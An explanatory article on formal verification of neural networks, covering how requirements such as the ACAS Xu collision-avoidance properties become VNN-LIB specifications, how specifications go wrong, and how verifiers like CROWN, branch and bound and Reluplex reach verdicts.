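# Formal verification of AI systems: how machine-checkable specifications are used in design and testing, and what they miss

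## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification means proving, mostly by computer, that a system satisfies a precisely written condition. Hardware designers routinely use it on circuits, and software engineers use it to find bugs in programs. Verifying a neural network means proving that its outputs satisfy such a condition for every input in a stated set, or finding an input that violates the condition.

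In neural network verification, the proof is about the network itself. People also speak of AI and formal verification when they mean language models that write proofs about ordinary software, which a separate program then checks. Such a proof establishes nothing about the model that wrote it.

### A network as a fixed function

A trained network is a function that maps numbers to numbers and always gives the same output for the same input. It computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a sum z into max(0, z), so positive values stay the same and negative ones become zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi,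 2021) starts with about the smallest network possible, which computes max(0, 2x + 1). It returns 7 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −2.

A slightly larger network shows why anyone would want a proof. In a set of lecture notes, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one with two inputs and three ReLU neurons that computes

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the whole expression is x₂ plus whatever x₁ has in excess of it. That is exactly the larger of the two inputs. Somebody chose those weights by hand, though, and trained weights rarely look so tidy. Bollig's second network has the same shape and messier numbers:

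0.24·max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

This network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It also seems to return the larger input, with a small error.

### The verification question

Suppose the second network should return roughly the larger of its inputs. To make this checkable, someone has to write a specification with an input condition (both inputs lie between 0 and 10) and an output condition (the output is within 0.1 of the larger input). The network passes the two tests above but violates the specification. At (10, 0), the sum inside the second neuron is negative, so the ReLU turns it into zero and the network returns 10.853. The violations fill a thin wedge along one edge of the input square, a little under 4% of its area.

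Now narrow the input condition, so that both inputs lie between 1 and 10. The sum in the second neuron can no longer fall below −1 + 1.13 = 0.13, so that neuron never switches off, and neither does the first. Only the third one changes state, at the line where x₁ equals x₂. That leaves two cases, and in each the network is a plain linear formula:

- where x₂ is the larger, the output is −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07;
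- where x₁ is the larger, it is 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ + 0.07.

A linear formula takes its extreme values at the corners of a region, so checking the corners is enough. The output never differs from the larger input by more than about 0.063. A few lines of arithmetic prove this for infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do. Real networks have far too many cases to check by hand, so verifiers (the programs that do this work) need cleverer methods, but they prove the same kind of result.

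In general, the question is whether the network's output f(x) satisfies the output condition for every x that satisfies the input condition. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, uses sets to express this, requiring that f(x) belong to 𝒴 whenever x belongs to 𝒳. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition with two predicates, one over the input region and one over the network's output.

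### Why "unsat" is good news

A "for all" statement fails if even one input violates it, so a verifier looks for an input that satisfies both the input condition and the *opposite* of the output condition. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this as a search for a counterexample. The problem becomes one that computer scientists have studied for decades, deciding whether a set of constraints has a solution, and verifiers report results in the terms of that field. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that a solution exists, and that solution is a counterexample. "Unsat" means that there is none, so the property holds.

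The convention of describing a counterexample rather than the desired property confuses newcomers, partly because the files that verifiers read follow it too. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a new version of the field's standard query language, includes a short query in the older version. Most of the query's lines bound the inputs, X0 to X9, and the last asserts that output Y0 is at most Y1. The engineer wants to prove the opposite, that Y0 always exceeds Y1 within those bounds. If the verifier establishes that no inputs satisfy the query, it has proved this.

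A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Many useful verifiers are sound but not complete. They compute bounds that contain every possible output of the network. If everything within those bounds satisfies the output condition, the property holds. If not, either the network violates the property or the bounds are too loose, and the verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases until it can decide every one, though in practice it may run out of time first.

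| Verdict | What it establishes, if the verifier is sound |
| --- | --- |
| Unsat (holds) | No input in the stated set breaks the output condition |
| Sat (violated) | At least one input does, and the verifier can show it |
| Unknown | Nothing: the method could not decide |
| Timeout | Nothing: the time allowed ran out |
| Error | Nothing: the program failed |

Researchers use "violated" in slightly different ways. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, an incomplete solver may return "violated" when only its outer bounds on the network's outputs break the condition, even if it hasn't found an input that does. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter rules for the field's annual contest. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run that input through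 the network themselves. Unknowns, timeouts and errors all score zero.

### ACAS Xu: a million tests and one proof

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At each moment it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The operational system stores its logic in large look-up tables, one for each possible previous advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table covers nearly 90 million discrete situations. Because the tables need a lot of memory for a drone's onboard computer, researchers trained neural networks to approximate them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the networks replace 2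 gigabytes of tables with less than 3 megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter between two aircraft. The designers fixed two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, at a few values each, and trained a separate network for every combination. That gave 45 networks. The remaining five quantities are the inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder");
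- the angle at which the intruder lies, measured from the drone's own heading;
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's;
- the drone's speed;
- the intruder's speed.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and returns five scores, one per advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is the one recommended. The networks were an early prototype and are tiny by today's standards.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. A table has a finite number of entries, so it could in principle be checked exhaustively. A network accepts any distance and any angle, so infinitely many untested encounters lie between any two that passed, and Katz and colleagues judged simulation insufficient for that reason. A proof covers every encounter in a region, including those never simulated. They proved, for example, that on 42 of the networks no encounter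 in a defined region with the intruder directly ahead leads to "clear of conflict".

In 2017, proving one property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. Verifying the same networks is now close to routine. The competition's version has ten properties spread over the 45 networks, making 186 questions, with 116 seconds allowed for each. Ladner and colleagues record that in 2026 three tools answered all of them, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding it violated in 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, is "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote much of the program at a person's direction. AI-written software can therefore verify neural networks, but whether that software is correct is a separate question.

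### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Each of those 47 violations is a breach of the specification, but not necessarily a dangerous behaviour. Engineers use *verification* to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether the specification captures what people want. A verifier can only do the first.

The original ACAS Xu study tested a property that proved stricter than necessary. It required, roughly, that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow, and it was false on 35 networks. The counterexamples were genuine, but Katz and colleagues report that, on reflection, the behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may be advised to keep turning even though the intruder is distant.

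The opposite error is harder to notice because no check fails. Boniol and colleagues compared the advisories of five of the 45 networks with the tables they were trained to imitate. The advisories matched 92% to 99% of the entries where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. Most of the standard properties hold on these networks despite this disagreement. The figures call for some caution because the comparison counts a weak left turn in place of a strong left as heavily as no turn at all, and because it appears in a paper that recommends a rival way of compressing the tables. Katz and colleagues also point out that a network, being continuous, can sometimes do better than the table it came from. Still, a gap this large means that the proved properties capture only a small part of what the designers wanted.

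Most networks, unlike ACAS Xu, have no table to compare against. Albarghouthi contrasts them with one of the first programs proved correct, Alan Turing's 1949 routine for computing factorials. The proof could cover everything the program was meant to do, because mathematics defines what a factorial is. No such definition exists for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, so a proof about a network that does these things can cover only particular properties that somebody has chosen, such as that a slight change to a picture should not change its label. Bollig similarly argues that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network to tell dogs from cats.

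## How a requirement becomes a specification

The engineers who designed ACAS Xu wanted its networks to treat a distant, slow aircraft as little cause for alarm. A verifier can't check this requirement until someone sets numerical thresholds for "distant", "slow" and "little cause for alarm" and converts them to the scale the network uses.

### From a sentence to a file

The wish became the first of the ten standard ACAS Xu properties. The manual of CAISAR, a verification platform from the French research institute CEA List, gives it in words: if the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. (A low score is a favourable one.) In physical units, this becomes:

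- distance to the intruder: at least 55,947.691 feet, about 17 kilometres;
- drone's speed: at least 1,145 feet per second;
- intruder's speed: at most 60 feet per second;
- score of "clear of conflict": at most 1,500.

The two angles are missing from the list, so the property covers an intruder in any direction and on any heading.

Networks train best on inputs of similar size, so the designers rescaled each quantity by subtracting a fixed number and dividing by another. For the drone's speed, which runs from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, they subtracted 650 and divided by 1,100, so 1,145 becomes 0.45. The same kind of conversion turns the intruder's speed of 60 into −0.45 and the distance threshold of 55,947.691 feet into 0.6. Because 0.6 is the round number, somebody probably chose the threshold on the network's scale and converted it back to feet. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot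 and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean of 7.51888 and a range of 373.95 for converting the score, which turn the limit of 1,500 into about 3.991.

The file also needs limits that the sentence never mentioned. Verifiers work on bounded regions, so the missing upper and lower bounds come from the full range of each quantity. As usual in these files, the last line describes a violation. With rounded numbers, the query looks like this:

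```
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))    (assert (<= X_0 0.68))   ; distance
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))   (assert (<= X_1 0.5))    ; any direction
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))   (assert (<= X_2 0.5))    ; any heading
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))   (assert (<= X_3 0.5))    ; fast drone
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))   (assert (<= X_4 -0.45))  ; slow intruder
(assert (>= Y_0 3.991))                           ; score too high
```

It's easy to get this conversion wrong without noticing. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes two versions of the networks, one that takes physical units and the competition's version, which needs rescaled numbers. If someone runs a query written in feet on the rescaled version, the verifier may still return a verdict, but for distances tens of thousands of times larger than any in the network's training data.

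Properties that only compare outputs require less of this work. Property 3, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A counterexample is an input for which its score, Y_0, is at most Y_1, Y_2, Y_3 and Y_4. Rescaling all five scores in the same way doesn't change which one is lowest.

### Families of properties

Property 1 is an if-then range. For bounds a, b on the inputs and c, d on the outputs, it has the form

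a ≤ x ≤ b ⟹ c ≤ f(x) ≤ d.

The aerospace company Collins uses this form for networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining working life. In the benchmark, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, sensor readings in given ranges must lead to an estimate in an expected range.

Local robustness starts from an example, and nobody has to interpret the inputs. Take an image x that the network assigns to class c, and write f_j for the score of class j. The network is locally robust at x, for a perturbation radius ε, if

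‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j.

The expression on the left is the largest change in any single input, so ε limits how much each pixel value may change. One competition benchmark uses small colour pictures of 3,072 values each and sets ε to 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Its files contain 3,072 pairs of bounds, and a counterexample is any picture within those bounds for which one of the nine other classes scores highest.

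Monotonicity requires that raising one input, with the rest held fixed, never lower the output:

x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ₖ = xₖ for all k ≠ i ⟹ f(x′) ≥ f(x).

Some database systems use neural networks to estimate how many records a query will return. Widening a query can't reduce the true number, so it shouldn't reduce the estimate either.

This formula involves two runs of the network, x and x′, neither of them fixed in advance. Researchers call such properties relational, or hyperproperties. Global robustness is the best-known one. In the version that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, adopt, it requires for all x and x′ in the whole input range that

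‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε ⟹ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Some requirements compare two runs of a network. In adaptive cruise control, for example, similar traffic should lead to similar control actions. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) formalises several more. Lipschitz continuity limits the change in the output to at most K times the change in the input, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖. Dependency fairness requires the same class for any two people whose data differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex. The two runs can also come from different networks. Proving |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ would establish that a compressed network g stays close to the original f.

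Relational properties such as global robustness are harder to check than local robustness. For local robustness, the right class is already known, so one run of the network shows whether x′ is a counterexample. A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network over the entire input range. Fukuda and colleagues still consider relational verification much underexplored.

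Invariance properties concern networks that control a machine. Let S be a set of states, for instance combinations of a car's position and speed. For every state s in S, two things must hold:

s is safe, and next(s, f(s)) is also in S,

where next gives the state that follows when the network's command f(s) takes effect. A machine that starts in S then stays in S, and so stays safe, however long it runs. In a benchmark called cersyve, a second network defines S, and the verifier has to check both conditions over the whole state space, which has between two and six dimensions. Most other benchmarks only cover small regions or parts of the space.

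### What VNN-LIB can express

VNN-LIB 1.0, the format of the file above, suits if-then ranges and local robustness much better than the rest. Alberti and colleagues say its designers had local robustness in mind. They reduce a 1.0 specification to a single formula: if every input lies within its bounds, then every output lies within its own bounds and one chosen output is no higher than certain others. A file could refer to only one network, with one input array and one output array, and to nothing inside the network. Roy and colleagues add that the format had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants.

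Specifications were laborious to write in VNN-LIB. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier with 792 inputs and 10 classes. Local robustness took one line on paper but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, and whoever wrote the specification had to convert "for all" by hand into a search for a counterexample.

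Benchmark designers have worked around VNN-LIB's limits by building the missing mathematics into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that predicts settings for an electricity grid, which must respect the grid's physical constraints. Checking this requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks, so they added layers that calculate the size of each violation. The specification then only has to set an upper limit on that size. In another benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its output must stay close to a linear formula in the inputs, so the permitted range changes with the input. The designers added a connection that carries the inputs straight to the output, where one more layer evaluates the formula.

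Boetius and Leue turn this trick into a general method. One hand-built network generates the inputs to compare, copies of the network under test process them, and a second hand-built network returns a number that is at least zero exactly when the results meet the requirement. ReLUs can compute much of what the hand-built networks need, since max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b. The verifier then checks whether the output of the combined network can fall below zero.

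The drawback is that the network in the proof is no longer the one that runs. The extra layers need checking too, because an error in them changes the specification without changing the VNN-LIB file. Sometimes the whole system is replaced. One database index is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determines which network runs next. Verifiers couldn't handle that switch, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to replace the tree, and a proof about that network doesn't apply to the original tree.

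Matthew Daggitt, one of the designers of VNN-LIB 2.0, announced its release on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. A 2.0 file declares each network it refers to, with the type and shape of every input and output. It can declare several networks, and it can refer to values inside them. This makes monotonicity easy to write. For a network with two inputs, the heart of the query is:

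```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (== A[0,1] C[0,1]))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The assertions describe a violation, in which the first input rises or stays the same, the second doesn't change, and the output falls. The "equal-to" line specifies that both declarations refer to the same network, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

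Version 2.0 also requires authors to choose a number type. Many verifiers calculate as if networks used exact real numbers, although computers round at every step. An author who writes "real" instead of "float32" permits this and accepts that the verdict may not hold for the network as it runs. To rule out ambiguity, Roy and colleagues defined every construct mathematically and checked the definitions with a proof assistant, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

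The arithmetic is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the electricity benchmark still needs its extra layers. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions. Only four of the thirty benchmarks, with 200 of the 3,618 questions, came in the new version alone.

### The embedding gap

A better file format doesn't restore the original units, such as feet and seconds. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the distance between the quantities that people reason about and the numbers that a network receives. Rescaling creates a mild form of this gap, and encoding categories as numbers creates a worse one. Suppose a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. The accurate input condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" adds cases for the verifier, so specifications usually use 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof for this wider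 range still covers both real values, but the verifier may raise a false alarm by returning a counterexample such as x = 0.97, which is neither "no" nor "yes".

A tool called Vehicle tackles the gap by translating the specification. Its authors, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, work through the case of a car that has to stay on a straight road in a changing crosswind, with a sensor that can be off by 0.25 metres. A separate proof about the car's motion establishes what the steering network must do. Write p for the current sensor reading, q for the previous one (both in metres from the middle of the road) and y for the network's output. Whenever p and q lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network must satisfy

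−1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25.

The network receives readings rescaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1], so p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4. Substituting turns the middle expression into y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. A violation on the low side is therefore

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75, with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625,

and a second query covers the high side. Nobody could recognise a car on a road in these numbers. The user of Vehicle writes the version in metres together with the rescaling rule, and the tool derives the two queries. An expert on cars can then review the specification without having to understand the network's inputs.

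CAISAR leaves the specification in physical units and edits the network, adding nodes that rescale the inputs and convert the outputs back. The approach works with nine existing tools, far more than Vehicle supports, but verifiers perform worse with the added nodes. Alberti and colleagues tested each of the ten ACAS Xu properties on one network, in its original and edited forms. The verifier PyRAT proved six properties on the original networks but only two on the edited ones, because it ran out of time on the other four. Another verifier, nnenum, remained fast but crashed on three properties.

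Both tools still need a person to supply the rescaling rule. If that rule is wrong, the specification will apply to the wrong inputs, even though the tool translated it correctly.

### How specifications go wrong

Suppose an engineer swaps two numbers, so that the query requires the drone's speed to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.45. No input meets both conditions, so there can be no counterexample, and the verifier returns "unsat" for any network. Such a specification is *vacuous*. An engineer can catch this error by first running the input conditions on their own and checking that the verifier doesn't return "unsat".

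At the other extreme, some specifications are so strict that no useful network can meet them. A first attempt at defining global robustness might require the network to assign the same class to any two inputs within ε of each other. Boetius and Leue point out that this forces the network to assign the same class to every input. A picture of a cat can be turned into a picture of a dog through a series of changes no larger than ε, and because each change must preserve the class, the network must classify the dog as a cat. Boetius and Leue propose either allowing small changes in the scores or adding an extra output with which the network can mark inputs near a boundary between classes.

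Their formula for monotonicity has a similar error. As printed, it orders the two inputs on one coordinate and leaves the other coordinates free. Two inputs that agree on that coordinate are then ordered both ways, so their outputs must be equal. A network can satisfy this only if its output doesn't depend on any other coordinate. They surely meant to hold the other coordinates fixed, as their fairness formula does. Anyone who ran the printed version would probably notice the error, because the verifier would return counterexamples that look harmless.

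A specification that is too narrow produces no such warning. The tutorials for CAISAR and Vehicle both describe ACAS Xu property 3 as covering an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. The formal property also requires the distance to be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a 300-foot band in a range of about 60,000 feet, and both aircraft to be flying at more than 950 feet per second. The intruder's relative heading must be at least 3.10 radians, where π, about 3.14, is exactly head-on. Because headings run from −π to π, the property includes an intruder that is one degree off head-on to one side but excludes one that is one degree off to the other, at about −3.12. A reader who knows only the English description would think the proof covers far more than it does. The region a specification covers can also be physically tiny. In one benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves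 by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A specification can also constrain the wrong quantity. ACAS Xu property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict", but the drone follows the advisory with the lowest score. A network could always score "clear of conflict" at 1,400 and the other four advisories at 1,000, which would satisfy the property without ever recommending "clear of conflict". Boetius and Leue acknowledge that dependency fairness has a similar flaw. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive attribute from the network, even if the network can infer the attribute from the other data.

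### Why researchers favour local robustness

Going by the descriptions and counts in Ladner and colleagues' report, about two thirds of the questions in the main track of the 2026 competition (some 2,200 of 3,373) are about whether a network gives the same answer throughout a region around a given example. Nearly half of those come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers, so the share overstates their variety, but no other type of question is nearly as common.

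Local robustness is easy to specify, mainly because it requires no knowledge of the task. This is most useful for images and text, where, as Alberti and colleagues note, fully defining correct behaviour is rarely practical. Each specification needs only a labelled example, a distance measure and a radius, so a short script can produce thousands of them from any dataset. By contrast, the ACAS Xu properties came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software.

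Local robustness is a convenient specification, and it also addresses a real problem. Accurate image classifiers change their answers after alterations that people can't see, and accuracy on test images doesn't reveal this. If the radius of permitted changes is small enough, every counterexample is plainly an error, so nobody has to ask an expert whether the behaviour might be acceptable, as happened with one of the original ACAS Xu properties. This makes local robustness a good test problem for people who build verifiers.

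Boetius and Leue object that local robustness gives no guarantee for inputs far from the known examples, which a network is very likely to meet in use. It also requires only that the network's answer stay the same, not that it be correct. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does so for every slightly altered version of the picture, is locally robust at that picture unless the specification requires the correct label.

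The objection is stronger against the field's reliance on local robustness than against the property itself. Local robustness was a sensible place to start, but its dominance shaped the file format, which made other properties awkward to express for almost a decade after the first ACAS Xu proofs. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes much of that obstacle, but there is still a shortage of people who can specify what a particular network should do.

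## How a verifier reaches a verdict, and on what size of network

A verifier can't try every input in a region, so it computes limits on what the network can return and tightens them until they settle the question. A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how this works:

y = g − h, where g = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h = ReLU(x).

The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the specification requires y ≤ 0.6. This network is small enough to check by hand. Below −0.5, both neurons return zero. Between −0.5 and 0, only g is active, and y climbs from 0 to 0.5. Above 0, both neurons grow at the same rate, so y stays at 0.5. The maximum of y is therefore 0.5, and the property holds with 0.1 to spare. A verifier has to reach the same conclusion by doing arithmetic on one neuron at a time.

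### Bounding the output

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value and passes these limits from layer to layer. For a layer with weights W and biases b, whose inputs lie between l and u, the new limits are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. In the example, x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so g lies between 0 and 1.5, and h lies between 0 and 1. The highest conceivable y is therefore 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

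That bound is correct but far too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. It combines g = 1.5, which requires x = 1, with h = 0, which requires x ≤ 0. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x, and the error compounds with each layer.

Linear relaxation keeps track of x. Write z for the sum that enters a neuron, and l and u for its limits. If l is at least 0, the neuron simply returns z, and if u is at most 0 it returns zero. Only a neuron whose range includes both signs needs an approximation. Researchers call such a neuron unstable. Between l and u the graph of the ReLU is a bent line, and two straight lines enclose it:

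a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent one. For g, with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, it gives g ≤ 0.75(x + 1). Because y subtracts h, an upper bound on y needs a lower bound on h, which is h ≥ a·x. Together these give

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − a·x = 0.75 + (0.75 − a)x.

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.75 + |0.75 − a|, so the bound depends on the slope a. Setting a = 0 gives a bound of 1.5, which is no better than the intervals. Setting a = 1 gives 1, and the best choice, a = 0.75, gives 0.75.

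A method called CROWN applies the same idea to deep networks. It starts at the output and replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of that neuron's coefficient. It then rewrites the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats these steps until it reaches the input. This produces two linear functions of the input that bound the network's output from above and below. CROWN needs l and u for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines, and it can get them by treating each neuron as an output.

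CROWN sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

No slope brings the bound in the example below 0.75, though. At x = 0, the upper line for g is at 0.75, although g is only 0.5, and no valid lower line for h can be above zero there. A verifier that only computes bounds would have to return "unknown".

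### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound overcomes this by dividing the problem into cases. In the procedure Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a queue of subproblems that starts with only the original problem. It takes a subproblem, computes a bound and checks the margin by which the bound satisfies the specification. If the margin is positive, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron and adds two subproblems to the queue, one in which the neuron's sum is at least zero and one in which it is negative. When the queue is empty, the property holds for every input. The process must end because the network becomes a linear formula once every neuron has a fixed state.

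In the example, the original problem has a margin of 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. Splitting neuron h means splitting at x = 0:

- For x between 0 and 1, h equals x. The sum entering g lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so g is active too, and y = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5.
- For x between −1 and 0, h is zero. The sum entering g lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line becomes g ≤ 0.5(x + 1), which is at most 0.5.

Both margins are now +0.1, which proves the property. Interval bounds alone would still give only y ≤ 1.5 when x is positive. Proving y ≤ 0.6 with them would require splitting the positive range of x into ten pieces, each 0.1 wide. Ten pieces are easy to check, but the same grid has 100 pieces for two inputs and 1,000 for three. Tighter bounds take more computation per case, but they usually reduce the total because there are fewer cases to check.

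The split at x = 0 fixed the state of h and narrowed the range of g. If the verifier had kept g's old range of −0.5 to 1.5, the upper line would still pass through 0.75 at x = 0, and the bound would still be 0.75 in both cases. Splitting g instead, at x = −0.5, would have worked even with the old ranges. Below −0.5 the bound is 0, and above it g equals x + 0.5, so a slope of 1 for h gives 0.5. Verifiers therefore put much effort into choosing which neuron to split and updating the ranges of the others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such update, which the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN calls Clip-and-Verify. The team reports that it cut running time by more than half in proofs that a network-controlled machine is stable.

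With only one input, fixing a neuron's state is the same as narrowing the input range. In a deep network it usually isn't, so the verifier has to use the condition z ≥ 0 another way. The β in α,β-CROWN is a multiplier that does this. When z ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, β·z is never negative, so adding it to an upper bound leaves the bound valid. The verifier then searches for the β that makes the final bound lowest. These calculations reduce to multiplying matrices, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very fast. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe software that bounds up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass.

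Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of subproblems a verifier visits. Ren and colleagues observed that the margin nearly always grows with each further split, so a verifier can split several neurons at once and skip the cases in between. On five small image classifiers, with search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems, this saved 17% to 30% of the time on average. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, instead check the cases most likely to contain a counterexample first. They report speed-ups of up to 80 times on 690 problems. Most of the gain comes on properties that turn out to be false, as one would expect, since a single counterexample ends the search, while a proof has to cover every case whatever the order.

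### Finding a counterexample

The tighter specification y ≤ 0.4 is false. At x = 0, the network returns ReLU(0.5) − ReLU(0) = 0.5. Every x above −0.1 is a counterexample, and these make up more than half of the input range.

Computing a bound can also produce candidate counterexamples. With a = 0, the relaxation gave the bound 0.75 + 0.75x, which is highest at x = 1. The verifier can run the network at that point, where the true output is 0.5. This is above the limit of 0.4 but below the original limit of 0.6, so x = 1 is a counterexample only for the lower limit. For the original limit it is a false alarm caused by the loose bound, and the verifier has to keep splitting.

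Most verifiers try a faster search before attempting a proof. They start from an arbitrary input and repeatedly move in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, a technique called projected gradient descent. From x = −0.3, where the output rises with x, the search soon gets past −0.1. From x = −0.8 it makes no progress, because the output is flat there and the slope gives no direction. Verifiers therefore usually restart the search many times from different points. Even if every restart fails, untested inputs could still violate the specification.

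### Exact methods

Before branch and bound with fast relaxations took over, researchers mostly translated the network into constraints and gave them to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming represents each unstable ReLU with an extra variable d that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on). For a neuron with input z between l and u and output r, four inequalities are enough:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·d, r ≤ z − l(1 − d).

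With d = 1 the inequalities force r = z, and with d = 0 they force r = 0. If d may also be a fraction, the last two inequalities combine into r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from before. So the exact method and the relaxation differ only in whether d has to be a whole number. The example has two such variables, and an exact solver finds that the highest possible y is 0.5.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handle either-or conditions and arithmetic together. The obvious way to use one is to describe each ReLU as either on or off and have the solver work through the combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools before 2017 could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

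Their program, Reluplex, put off splitting neurons into cases for as long as it could. It extended the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, so that a neuron's output could temporarily be wrong for its input. Suppose Reluplex is looking for a violation of y ≤ 0.6 and tries y = 0.7. It might start with x = 0, g = 0.7 and h = 0. These values satisfy y = g − h, but g should be 0.5. Raising x to 0.2 makes g correct, but h should now be 0.2. Correcting h lowers y to 0.5, which is no longer a violation. When such repairs keep repeating without reaching a solution, Reluplex splits the neuron into its two states. On the ACAS Xu networks it could leave many ReLUs unsplit, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

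Newer tools still use the older ideas. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, records combinations of neuron states that can't occur, a technique taken from SMT solvers. In the example, g can't be off while h is on, since x would have to be both below −0.5 and above 0. NeuralSAT would record this once and skip every later case that contains the combination.

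### Why some networks will always be hard

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. ("Complete" here is unrelated to its meaning in "complete verifier.") NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Verification belongs to NP when the task is to find a counterexample, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed one. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

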